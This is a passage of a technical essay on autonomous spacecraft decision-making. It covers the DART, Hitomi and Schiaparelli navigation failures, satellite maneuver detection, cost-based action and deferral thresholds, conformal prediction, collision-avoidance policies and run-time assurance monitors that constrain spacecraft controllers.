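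The software can also look for a pattern in the mismatches. When nothing is wrong, they scatter on both sides of zero, so if they are independent, the average of 25 has an expected spread of 3 metres in this example. A steady 10-metre mismatch would give that average a d² of about 11 and fail the test. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar case for tracking how mismatches change over time, because many existing detectors do not do this explicitly. That work concerns road vehicles, which move very differently from satellites.

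Interference with satellite navigation is a growing part of the incidents recorded by Peled and colleagues. They count a surge of false signals affecting many flights in one region as a single incident, so their totals understate the number of receivers affected.

*Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes how one satellite can locate a ground transmitter of false navigation signals in a single pass. As the satellite approaches and then moves away, its distance from the transmitter changes at a rate that depends on where the transmitter is. The researchers recover that rate from the received signal and use it to estimate the transmitter's location.

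A test of the method, run with the satellite company Spire Global, used a transmitter at a known ground station and a receiver in low orbit. The transmitter broadcast outside the frequency bands reserved for satellite navigation. The experiment supports using satellites to monitor interference, but it did not test whether a satellite could detect that its own navigation was false and keep flying safely.

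### DART and the sensor that overruled the estimate

Official inquiries into three lost or damaged missions show what can happen after a cross-check finds a mismatch. All three spacecraft used software that followed fixed rules, not machine learning, and in each case a rule gave priority to the wrong data.

NASA launched DART on 15 April 2005 to show that a spacecraft could approach another satellite without help from the ground. Its target was MUBLCOM, a satellite launched in 1999 for a US defence research agency. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* summarises an inquiry whose full report NASA withheld under export controls.

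The bad reading came from DART's main GPS receiver, which measured speed with a constant error of about 0.6 metres per second. DART's software compared its estimated position with the measured one and, when the two differed too much, discarded the estimate and restarted from the receiver's data, including the faulty speed. The new estimate then drifted away from the measurements until the software reset it again, about once every three minutes. An uncorrected error of 0.6 metres per second adds up to 108 metres in that time.

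The team had also lowered the gain shortly before launch without adequate testing, so the software gave the measurements too little weight to correct the estimate. The investigators found that the original gain would have broken the cycle. Preflight simulations could not reveal the problem, because the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly.

DART repeatedly fired its thrusters to correct errors that were partly imaginary. Ground staff noticed the high fuel use but could not intervene, because DART was not designed to receive commands.

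DART also carried a laser sensor that could measure the distance to MUBLCOM independently. The software would turn on the distance measurement only after DART passed through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the measurement stayed off. It still received accurate directions to MUBLCOM, so it steered straight at the satellite without an accurate measure of how far away it was.

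The last safeguard was a collision-avoidance function, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system. It activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact and could not take effective action. When the spacecraft collided, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation data showed it 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. Just under four minutes later, DART began its automatic retirement because the software had calculated that it was almost out of fuel, although about 30 percent was left.

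Both spacecraft stayed in orbit, and MUBLCOM resumed working. The inquiry recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry collision sensing completely independent of the main navigation sensors. It also found that the team had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not what would happen if it continued to work but did so badly.

### Hitomi and the estimate that overruled the sensor

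The Japanese space agency JAXA lost its X-ray satellite Hitomi on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Hitomi's software normally calculated the satellite's orientation from gyroscopes and a star tracker. The gyroscopes gave frequent readings but had a small constant error, or bias, which the software estimated by comparing their readings with the star tracker's. Uncorrected, a bias of 0.01 degrees per second adds up to an error of 0.1 degrees in ten seconds.

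JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the failure from telemetry and simulations. After Hitomi turned towards a new target, the software restarted its bias estimate with settings that made it too large at first. The star tracker should have soon corrected the estimate, as on earlier turns, but it lost its lock on the stars almost immediately, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. Hitomi was pointing steadily, but the software calculated that it was turning and used the reaction wheels (spinning wheels that control orientation) to stop the supposed motion. This made the satellite rotate.

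The star tracker recovered within about four minutes and measured the true orientation. By then its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than 1 degree, since an error growing at 21.7 degrees per hour reaches that size in less than three minutes. Under one of its rules, the software treated such a difference as a star-tracker error. The rule was meant to block occasional noise, but it rejected every correct reading, so the software kept using the false estimate.

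Hitomi had a second star tracker, but engineers had not finished adjusting the trackers, and only one was in use that day. It also had Sun sensors, which could have shown that the satellite was turning away from the Sun. The designers chose not to use them for this check because the sensors' accurate field of view was narrower than the satellite's normal range of angles, and they wanted to avoid unnecessary interruptions to observations. The software instead calculated the Sun's direction from its own orientation estimate, so the error in that estimate carried over into the check meant to detect it.

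The rotation continued for about six hours. The magnetic devices that should have slowed the reaction wheels did not work properly because the orientation estimate was wrong, and the wheels approached their limit. JAXA concluded that the satellite then switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to find the Sun. A contractor's employee had earlier entered some thruster settings with the wrong sign, and nobody had checked them in a simulator. The thrusters made Hitomi spin faster until its solar panels and an extended section broke off.

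JAXA found that the project's requirements described good observing conditions in detail but included little about safety. Engineers had considered an automatic alarm for when the software stopped accepting star-tracker data. They left this monitoring to ground staff instead, but did not communicate the procedure adequately.

### Schiaparelli and the check with a time limit

Europe's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software combined two measurements it had already found inconsistent. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a shortened version of the inquiry report, traces the error to the opening of the parachute, when the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure and the sensor signalled that it had reached its limit.

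The signal lasted much longer than engineers expected. While it was on, the software calculated orientation as if the lander were rotating constantly at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was off by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

The radar altimeter then correctly measured the distance to the ground. To get the height, the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from vertical. For example, a measured distance of 3.7 kilometres and an angle of 165 degrees would give a height of about minus 3.6 kilometres.

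The software checked the radar against the rotation sensor and detected the inconsistency. But the designers had assumed that any mismatch would come from the radar, and they knew that the lander could not land without it. So after the check had failed for more than five seconds, the software accepted the radar data without checking whether the orientation it used to interpret them was correct.

Because the calculated height was below ground level, the software released the parachute early. It fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30 and activated equipment meant for after landing, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at roughly 540 kilometres per hour.

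A few simple checks could have exposed the error. Height cannot be negative during a descent, and it cannot fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been nearly upside down. The investigators recommended checks like these and backup modes for landing when some data are unreliable. They believed a soft landing might still have been possible if the software had used the radar to correct the orientation.

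A designer therefore has to decide in advance what happens when two sources disagree. DART restarted its estimate from the sensor reading, Hitomi kept its estimate, and Schiaparelli combined the two after a time limit. Each rule was reasonable for the fault its designers expected. Reviewers should test such a rule by making each source wrong in turn, and look for a third measurement that doesn't depend on the disputed estimate.

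### Tracking another satellite

Operators apply the same test to objects they don't control. They predict what each radar or telescope should observe if the object stays in its known orbit, and investigate when the observation differs too much from the prediction. The object may have manoeuvred, but a clock error, a late measurement or a mistaken identity can produce the same discrepancy. Late measurements are a particular risk when satellites share observations because, as Wang explains, their links are intermittent and the delays vary.

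Combining different kinds of sensor helps because each measures something the others do not. A telescope gives a precise direction but no distance, so one short set of images is rarely enough to determine an orbit. Radar supplies the distance. A radio receiver may help identify a satellite that is transmitting.

The search for Hitomi used all three kinds of evidence. The American military's space operations centre published the paths of 11 pieces, and JAXA traced them back to nearly the same path as Hitomi at 10:37 a.m. Japanese time. The American centre estimated that the break-up happened at 10:42, give or take 11 minutes. The two times agree, but they should not count as independent confirmations because JAXA's calculation used the American tracks. Telescope observations, which were more independent, showed regular changes in brightness consistent with a spinning object. JAXA found that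 the rate roughly matched the spin speed at which the solar panels would break.

JAXA received radio signals on three occasions after the break-up and hoped that Hitomi was still working. The frequencies did not match Hitomi's, and JAXA concluded that the signals had come from something else.

Small manoeuvres are harder to detect than a break-up. *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (Han, Choi and Kong, 2026) starts from a common method that runs two estimates side by side, one assuming that the satellite is coasting and the other allowing for a manoeuvre. Before each new measurement, the software blends the two according to how probable a manoeuvre seems. After a small thruster firing, this blending pulls the coasting estimate towards the new path. The coasting estimate then fits the measurements better, which weakens the evidence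 that the satellite has manoeuvred.

Their solution adds a third estimate, which assumes the satellite is coasting. It uses the same measurements as the other two but is never blended with them. The d² from this reference determines how readily the software switches to the manoeuvre estimate. In simulations, four telescopes in space tracked a geostationary satellite, taking measurements every minute. The method detected speed changes of 1 to 3 metres per second, which the version with fixed settings rarely detected. Its rate of false declarations stayed below the 5 percent the researchers had set for the reference, but even a few percent could mean many false alerts for operators watching thousands of satellites.

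The reference estimate protects against errors caused by blending, but not against false measurements, because it uses the same data as the other estimates. The four sensors are all telescopes, so they would all lose the satellite when it entered the Earth's shadow. A radar would provide the cross-domain verification that this arrangement lacks.

Han and colleagues model each manoeuvre as an instant change of speed, but a satellite with weak thrusters may fire them for hours. *Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations* (2025) addresses long manoeuvres and uses data from real manoeuvres by Sentinel-3A and Sentinel-6A, two European Earth-observation satellites. These were routine, so they don't show how well the method would work against an operator trying to avoid detection.

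### Position is not intent

As with a rocket launch, confirming that an object moved doesn't show why it moved. The manoeuvres that Han and colleagues detected include thruster firings of the size that geostationary satellites routinely use to hold their position. DART flew into another satellite because of a navigation error, but an observer with accurate radar and telescope data could have confirmed the whole approach and still mistaken it for an attack. Hitomi's break-up could also have looked like damage from a weapon.

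Suppose operators use two kinds of sensor to confirm 100 close approaches, one of which is hostile. Better sensors could reduce the error in each position from 60 metres to 6, but the other 99 approaches would still be harmless.

Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere. The early-warning satellite's operators could check whether the object's owner had announced the manoeuvre, whether the object had approached other satellites before, and whether the owner replied to a query. They could also watch whether the object changed course to follow their satellite after it moved. If it did, the approach was probably deliberate, but they still wouldn't know whether the object had come to inspect the satellite or to damage it.

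## Setting the confidence needed before the system acts

Even after checking an object's movements and history, the early-warning satellite's operators can only estimate the probability that its approach is hostile. Before they let software act on that estimate, they have to decide how high the probability must be, which depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### Weighing two mistakes

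Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_false the cost of acting when there is no threat, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting is a mistake only if there is no threat, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

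p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The figures in the examples below are invented. Suppose failing to avoid a real threat does 50 times as much harm as a needless manoeuvre. The software should then move the satellite whenever the probability of a real threat is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent, even if the alarm is very probably false.

Now suppose the choice is whether to destroy the object. A wrongful attack gets a harm score of 1,000, because nobody can undo it and it could start a war. Failing to attack gets only 10, because the satellite could probably still escape by moving. The threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 99 percent.

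A cautious system should therefore manoeuvre at low confidence but attack only at very high confidence. A single rule such as "act at 90 percent" would be wrong for both. The satellite would stay in place during threats it should have avoided, and the rule would permit an attack with an expected loss of 100 when the expected loss from holding fire is 9.

The formula also assumes that the action works. If the manoeuvre saves the satellite only half the time, it prevents a loss of 25 on average instead of 50, and the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 26, or about 4 percent.

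Choosing the costs is harder than doing the arithmetic, and only partly a technical task. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish risk tolerance, how much risk a society or person will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that others decide how much is acceptable. He also observed that harms don't simply add up, since many people would consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people each disabled for a day.

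Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over this decision for military AI. They are mainly concerned with large general-purpose models, but a designer of satellite software can make the same kind of decision by filling in a settings file. For example, raising the cost assigned to a lost satellite from 50 to 500 lowers the manoeuvre threshold from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A reviewer should ask who approved each cost, as well as whether the software applies the formula correctly.

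### When to defer

The software can also defer to a person. A rule that the computer scientist C. K. Chow published in 1970 compares the loss from deferring with the expected loss from a mistake. If an error has a loss of 1 and the model's confidence is c, deciding alone has an expected loss of 1 − c. If deferring has a loss of 0.05, the software should decide alone only when its confidence is above 95 percent. If a person could not answer quickly and the loss from deferring were 0.3, the required confidence would fall to 70 percent.

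This version of Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad. When some errors are worse than others, there are two thresholds, and the software should defer between them. In the manoeuvre example, a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a miss has a penalty of 50, and we assume deferral has a penalty of 0.5. The software should ignore the object when p is below 1 percent, because the expected penalty for ignoring it, 50p, is then less than 0.5. It should move the satellite when p is above 50 percent, because the expected penalty for moving, 1 − p, is then less than 0.5. Between those values, it should ask for more data.

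The 2 percent threshold therefore applies only when there is no time to ask. As the object approaches, waiting becomes more dangerous, so the penalty for deferring rises. The two thresholds move closer together and meet at about 2 percent when the penalty reaches 0.98.

Deferral also does more harm when operators are busy. Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts a day and defers 30 percent of them to analysts. If each deferred alert takes ten minutes to review, they require 50 hours of work a day. That backlog could delay the review of an urgent case, so designers should estimate the workload and delay from deferral on a bad day as well as a normal one.

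### When the model's confidence is wrong

These thresholds all assume that p is correct, but a model only estimates it. Suppose a model assigns 99 percent confidence to each of 1,000 decisions. If it is well calibrated, about 10 will be wrong. If it is right only 90 percent of the time, about 100 will be wrong. For the irreversible attack, a true probability of 99 percent makes the expected losses from attacking and holding fire almost equal, at 10 and 9.9. At 90 percent, the expected loss is 100 from attacking and 9 from holding fire. An overconfident estimate could therefore make the software choose the much worse option even though it appears to follow the rule.

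Testing can detect poor calibration, but high thresholds require many tests. To show with 95 percent statistical confidence that a model is right at least 99 percent of the time, testers would need about 300 independent cases with no errors. For 99.9 percent, they would need about 3,000. The cases must also resemble those in which the model will be used.

For missile warning, developers would have to simulate most of these cases. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the simulations would depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles, and that intelligence may be wrong. A model trained mostly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

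Simulated data can also distort the confidence score by making attacks look more common than they are. Suppose half of the training examples are attacks. If a model that is well calibrated on such data reports 99 percent confidence, the evidence is 99 times as likely to appear in an attack as in a harmless event. With a true prior of one in a million, as in the earlier two-channel calculation, the same evidence implies only about a 0.01 percent probability of attack. Engineers can correct the score for the true prior, but only if they know it needs correcting.

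Operators may not notice the problem. Falcone and colleagues explain that a system can seem more accurate than it is because it correctly reports "no attack" almost all the time. Thousands of days without an attack provide evidence about how often it raises false alarms, but almost none about whether it would recognise an attack.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to a model without trusting the model's stated confidence. It produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent.

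Suppose engineers have 999 images of known objects that they did not use to train the model. For each image, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 950th as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.80, then for each new image the system keeps every label the model gives a probability of at least 20 percent.

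For a new object, the model might give 55 percent to "inspection satellite", 30 percent to "weapon" and 15 percent to "debris". Only the first two labels reach 20 percent, so the set contains both, and the software should defer because they call for different responses. If the model gives 97 percent to "debris", the set contains only that label. If no label reaches 20 percent, the set is empty and the software should also defer.

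The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce large sets that rarely settle which label is right.

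The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so it can hold even when the system fails on the rare ones that matter most. If 20 of 1,000 objects are weapons, the system could leave "weapon" out of the sets for all 20 and still be right 98 percent of the time. Engineers can calibrate each type of object separately, but a useful 99 percent guarantee for weapons would require at least 99 examples of weapons.

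Sets with a single label can be wrong more than 5 percent of the time, even when the guarantee across all sets is 95 percent. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain a single label. The guarantee allows about 50 errors across the 1,000 sets, and if all of them occur in those 500, the software will be wrong in 10 percent of the cases where it acts alone. Designers who let the system act whenever only one label remains need to measure the error rate in those cases directly.

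The guarantee can fail when conditions change. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues tested this with noise measurements from wing sections in a wind tunnel. They chose test cases with a different mix of conditions from the calibration cases, and ranges meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so noticeably less often. Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the new ones largely fixed the problem, but doing so requires knowing or estimating how the conditions have changed.

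Another remedy is to adjust the cutoff as results come in. A method Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 makes the sets larger after an error and smaller after a success. It stayed close to its target on stock-market data that included sudden changes. But it needs the right answer after each prediction, and satellite operators may never find out why an unknown object approached.

Deliberate attacks are a harder case, because an adversary picks the input that the model handles worst. In 2022 Asaf Gendler and colleagues showed that after small adversarial changes to photographs, the sets of labels produced by standard conformal prediction included the correct one much less often than guaranteed. Their modified method, which adds random noise to the images, restored the guarantee for changes up to a fixed size. An attacker who uses a decoy or paints a satellite can exceed that limit.

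None of these experiments involved military satellites. For the early-warning satellite, conformal prediction would be a reasonable way to decide which routine cases to defer, but its guarantee should not be the reason for permitting an irreversible action.

### Fast warnings and unambiguous warnings

American missile warning shows how different consequences can lead to different rules for the same sensors. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed covers warnings to troops in a particular region and to national leaders.

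Theatre missiles have short flight times, so regional commanders adopted a strategy called "assured" warning, which prioritizes the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and openly accepts more false reports as a result. Troops may die if they receive no warning, whereas sheltering needlessly only takes some of their time. If a missed missile were 100 times as harmful as a needless alarm, the formula would put the threshold at about 1 percent.

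The instruction handles errors in a way that fits this balance. If a theatre unit releases a false report, it must immediately send a cancellation and correct the report by voice. If the unit fails to release a valid report, the instruction classifies the error as a "mission failure". If a fault keeps producing false reports, the unit may stop transmitting until the fault is fixed.

Strategic warning supports decisions about nuclear war. The instruction leaves "little room for error" and requires this warning to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. For equipment meant to keep working until an attack destroys it, the instruction permits slower reports, but they must still be accurate and unambiguous, which is roughly the opposite of the theatre rule.

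Hayes doubts that anyone can meet the strategic standard. He argues that real information is usually degraded, and that basing designs and decisions on "unambiguous" data is often misleading, "if not delusional". A numerical threshold would at least make the remaining uncertainty visible, but the public version of the instruction does not give one.

Hayes also worries that a centralised warning system could now spread an error from one region within seconds. In the 1980s, he writes, experts took some comfort from the loose connections between regional commands, which could dampen an error before it spread. An AI that merges theatre and strategic data could cause a similar problem if it treated a report released under the lenient rule as though it had met the strict one. Each report should therefore carry a label showing which rule it met.

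### When satellites move out of the way

Collision avoidance has a low threshold for action, and the numbers are public. Operators calculate the probability that two objects will collide from their predicted paths, their sizes and the uncertainty in their positions.

NASA's collision avoidance handbook recommends acting when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, a widely accepted threshold. A more cautious mission can use 1 in 100,000. In a report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) gives a threshold of 3 in 10 million for its Starlink satellites, along with rules about how closely another object will pass.

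The cost formula shows how different these policies are. If cost were the only consideration, each threshold would imply a different cost for a collision relative to a needless manoeuvre.

| Policy | Act above | Implied cost of a collision, if a needless manoeuvre costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, standard | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| NASA, more cautious | 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| SpaceX | 3 in 10 million | About 3.3 million |

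These values are illustrative, not the operators' own estimates. NASA explains that the choice of threshold also depends on how many close approaches an operator can handle. SpaceX may find a low threshold manageable because its satellites plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres automatically. It also has good reason to fear debris in orbits that thousands of its own satellites use.

SpaceX reported 207,152 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, 65,137 by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation. These figures equal average annual rates of about 36 manoeuvres for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. If every manoeuvre had responded to a collision probability exactly at the threshold, and SpaceX had made none of them, it would have expected only about 0.06 collisions in those six months. Many of the actual probabilities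 were probably higher, but with a threshold this low, almost all of the manoeuvres must still have been unnecessary in hindsight.

The trend is harder to interpret. Starlink satellites made 144,404 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, but de Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold, which makes it difficult to tell how dangerous the orbits had become. The constellation has also grown, from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, according to Pultarova (2026) in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

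Even a very small risk adds up over this many manoeuvres. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a collision probability of about one in a million, and that SpaceX could reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision over those million manoeuvres is about 63 percent. However, Starlink satellites now start to move at a lower probability than Lewis's figure, 3 in 10 million. If that much risk remained after each manoeuvre, the chance would be about 26 percent. Operators of large fleets therefore need a limit on total risk as well as a threshold for each event.

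A low collision probability can also mean that operators know too little about where the satellites are. Suppose two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres are predicted to pass 200 metres apart. If the typical error in their relative position is 50 metres in each direction, the probability of a collision is about 7 in a million, because a 200-metre miss is fairly certain. With an error of 140 metres, it rises to about 9 in 10,000, well above NASA's threshold. With an error of 1,000 metres, it falls to about 5 in 100,000, below the threshold again. It falls because the possible positions are spread over such a large area that a collision at any one point seems unlikely, even though the satellites are no safer.

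NASA therefore advises operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on. For example, they should not normally rely on a predicted position if the prediction extends further ahead than the length of the tracking period it is based on. SpaceX reports a related problem with other operators' data, some of which include unrealistically small uncertainties or physically implausible paths.

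NASA explains that an early manoeuvre can be smaller, while waiting gives operators time to collect measurements that usually show the manoeuvre is unnecessary. If orbital effects are ignored, moving a satellite by 1 kilometre takes a change in speed of about 0.03 metres per second with ten hours left, and about 1.7 metres per second, 60 times as much, with ten minutes left. Whenever the satellite moves, NASA recommends cutting the collision probability to about 3 percent of the threshold without raising the probability for any other close approach above the threshold.

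Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, argues that crossing a threshold should not by itself authorise a change of orbit. The probability is a model-dependent estimate, and automation can turn it into an order without anyone deciding that it should. The right response to the same probability may depend on the age of the data, the fuel left, whether the other satellite can move and whether a crewed spacecraft is nearby. In the formula, these conditions change either the costs or the reliability of p, so a fixed threshold is only a shortcut for when they stay roughly constant.

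### How an adversary could exploit a threshold

Critics of high thresholds argue that delay could leave a satellite too little time to escape. Falcone and colleagues describe a similar time pressure in nuclear warning. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach its target, and planners allow at least five of those for launching a counterstrike. That leaves at most about 25 minutes for detection, assessment, contacting the president and the decision itself.

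Delay also gives an adversary a reason to create doubt. Falcone and colleagues warn that a nuclear power could hide incoming missiles to shorten the time for a decision, while a terrorist group could inject false signals to provoke a launch. Raising the threshold makes it harder to provoke a launch with false signals, but it also makes hiding missiles more effective.

An adversary who knows the threshold can also stay just below it. Suppose software moves an early-warning satellite when the probability of a threat reaches 2 percent. An adversary's satellite could approach over several weeks in many small steps that each look like ordinary station-keeping. Its operator could also make unannounced manoeuvres that increase the uncertainty in the satellite's position, and so reduce the calculated probability of a collision.

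An attacker could also do the opposite and cross the threshold repeatedly to make the defender respond. If each needless manoeuvre counts as a loss of 1, 50 false approaches would hurt the defender as much as losing the satellite. The formula doesn't account for this danger because it treats each decision separately. Like false missile warnings, the false approaches might also make operators slow to believe a real one.

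Starlink's records show that a single object can trigger many manoeuvres. One Chinese satellite accounted for 1,809 in six months, and the ten objects that SpaceX lists as the most frequent causes accounted for 13,541, about 6.5 percent of the total. SpaceX does not accuse their operators of doing this on purpose, and several of the objects belong to commercial companies. But an adversary could choose an orbit that had the same effect.

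A cautious operator known for moving its satellites can also end up having to do more of the avoiding. SpaceX reports that other satellites moved to avoid its own fewer than 20 times in the six months, excluding moves made under agreements to share responsibility. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, told Pultarova that predictions are so uncertain that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts", which uses up fuel and shortens their working lives.

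### Replies to the critics

Adding up the evidence over time can catch an adversary who stays below the threshold. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that an object is hostile, and each of three independent manoeuvres is three times as likely from a hostile satellite as from a harmless one. Each manoeuvre judged separately would raise the probability only to about 0.3 percent, but together they raise it to about 2.6 percent, enough to cross the 2 percent threshold.

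Keeping the exact threshold secret would also make it harder to exploit, but complete secrecy has risks. Raju (2025), in *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space*, finds that even allied states have no agreed thresholds for escalation in space, and argues that unpredictability encourages miscalculation. An operator could announce the distance at which it will ask an approaching satellite's owner for an explanation, but keep secret the probability at which its software will act.

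The operator can guard against repeated provocations by setting a fuel budget and raising C_false as the fuel runs down. The software can also choose a response that uses less fuel if each action has its own threshold, as in the following invented example. The cost of a miss is lower for the last two actions because the satellite might still escape by moving.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Cost of a miss | Act above |
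|---|---|---|---|
| Point another sensor at the object | 0.1 | 10 | 1 percent |
| Make a small manoeuvre | 1 | 50 | 2 percent |
| Make a large manoeuvre that interrupts missile warning | 20 | 50 | 29 percent |
| Jam the object temporarily | 200 | 20 | 91 percent |
| Destroy the object | 1,000 | 10 | 99 percent |

If an adversary stayed below the threshold for jamming, the system would still check with a second sensor and might make a small manoeuvre. An adversary who deliberately crossed the lower thresholds would do only modest harm each time. Fixed limits on manoeuvres and legal approval rules still apply, so the table does not determine what the software may do on its own.

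Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026), which summarises Oktenli's article, attributes a similar arrangement to the European Space Agency. Operators would approve small, reversible corrections in advance, while large orbit changes and moves near protected zones would have to meet stricter conditions. The system would also separate situation assessment, decision-making and the authority to act.

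Whether an action is reversible depends partly on what the other side knows. Raju points out that the target of a temporary cyberattack may not know how long it will last or assume that it is temporary. Even an unarmed approach could be very dangerous if a rival believed its nuclear command satellites were under threat. A designer who rates the harm from jamming as low because it stops at the press of a button may therefore set the confidence threshold for it much too low.

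Some irreversible actions can begin after a delay, during which people can still cancel them. Falcone and colleagues support a policy called "decide under attack", proposed by the retired admiral James Winnefeld. After a warning, the president could order a delayed nuclear response and cancel it if the warning proved false. They argue that the United States can accept the delay, citing simulations in which hundreds of its land-based missiles survive a first strike. In the formula, forces that can survive an attack reduce the harm from waiting, so leaders can demand stronger evidence.

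The proposal works only if the cancellation gets through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake a warning across several systems, provoke the order and then disrupt communications. They reply that if the warning was false, other means of communication should still be available. But if the adversary has disrupted those too, the delayed order would take effect by default on false evidence. Requiring someone to confirm the order before it takes effect would avoid this danger, but a real attack that cut communications could then prevent the response.

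## Limiting what a spacecraft may do on its own

A confidence threshold determines whether software may act, but it doesn't control how the software acts. A patrol satellite with permission to inspect an unknown object could still approach too fast or fire its thrusters for too long. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from an American professional society for aerospace engineers, defines an autonomous system as one that achieves its goals "within delegated and bounded authority". Run-time assurance enforces such bounds during flight with a simple, separately verified monitor that overrides any command from a complex controller that would break a safety limit.

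### Checking each command

When the AI proposes a command, such as a thruster firing, the monitor predicts the spacecraft's resulting position and speed. If both stay within the limits, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor either substitutes a command from a verified backup controller or changes the AI's command just enough to make it safe.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues point out in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) that the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works. The same monitor can check a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without verifying the monitor again, as long as the spacecraft and its limits stay the same.

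A spacecraft can be within every limit and already be unable to stop in time, so the monitor has to account for braking. As an illustration, suppose the patrol satellite must stay outside a keep-out boundary around the unknown object. It is 50 metres from the boundary and can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. If d is the distance and a is the braking, the highest safe closing speed is

v = √(2ad) = √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1.0 metre per second.

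If the AI commands 1.5 metres per second, the monitor overrides it, because the satellite would need 112.5 metres to stop. At 150 metres from the boundary, the same command would be safe.

### Switching to a backup or adjusting the command

A switching monitor lets the AI's commands through until the next one would be unsafe, then hands control to the backup. This method is simple, but the change of control can be abrupt.

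A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a formula, h, that measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The monitor accepts a command only if

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α(h) is a function that the designer chooses, which is zero at the edge and grows with the margin. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all once it reaches zero. A spacecraft that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, as long as it always has enough thrust to meet the condition. If the AI's command fails the test, the monitor looks for the closest command that passes.

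In the braking illustration, h can be the margin, meaning the distance left after full braking, d − v²/(2a). A satellite closing at 0.8 metres per second needs 32 metres to stop, so at 50 metres its margin is 18 metres. Suppose the designer lets the margin shrink by at most 5 percent each second, which here is 0.9 metres. Coasting uses up 0.8 metres of margin each second, so the monitor permits it. Accelerating towards the object at 0.01 metres per second squared would use up 1.6 metres of margin each second, so the monitor cuts the acceleration to about 0.001 metres per second squared.

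The table shows how the two methods would treat that request for full acceleration at three distances, always with a closing speed of 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance to boundary | Margin | Switching monitor | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 18 metres | Allows the full acceleration | Cuts the acceleration to about an eighth |
| 42 metres | 10 metres | Allows the full acceleration | Brakes at about 0.004 metres per second squared |
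| 32 metres | 0 metres | Brakes fully | Brakes fully |

### When the monitor has the wrong position

The guarantee depends on an accurate state estimate. Suppose the navigation system in the illustration overstates the range by 10 metres. When the software puts the satellite 50 metres from the boundary, it is actually 40 metres away. The monitor permits a speed of 1.0 metres per second, but the correct limit at 40 metres is about 0.89. A satellite travelling at 1.0 metres per second would cross the boundary at about 0.45 metres per second, even if it braked fully from that moment.

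An error in measured speed can be worse. If the error were as large as DART's, about 0.6 metres per second, a spacecraft closing at 1.5 metres per second could measure its speed as 0.9 and pass the check.

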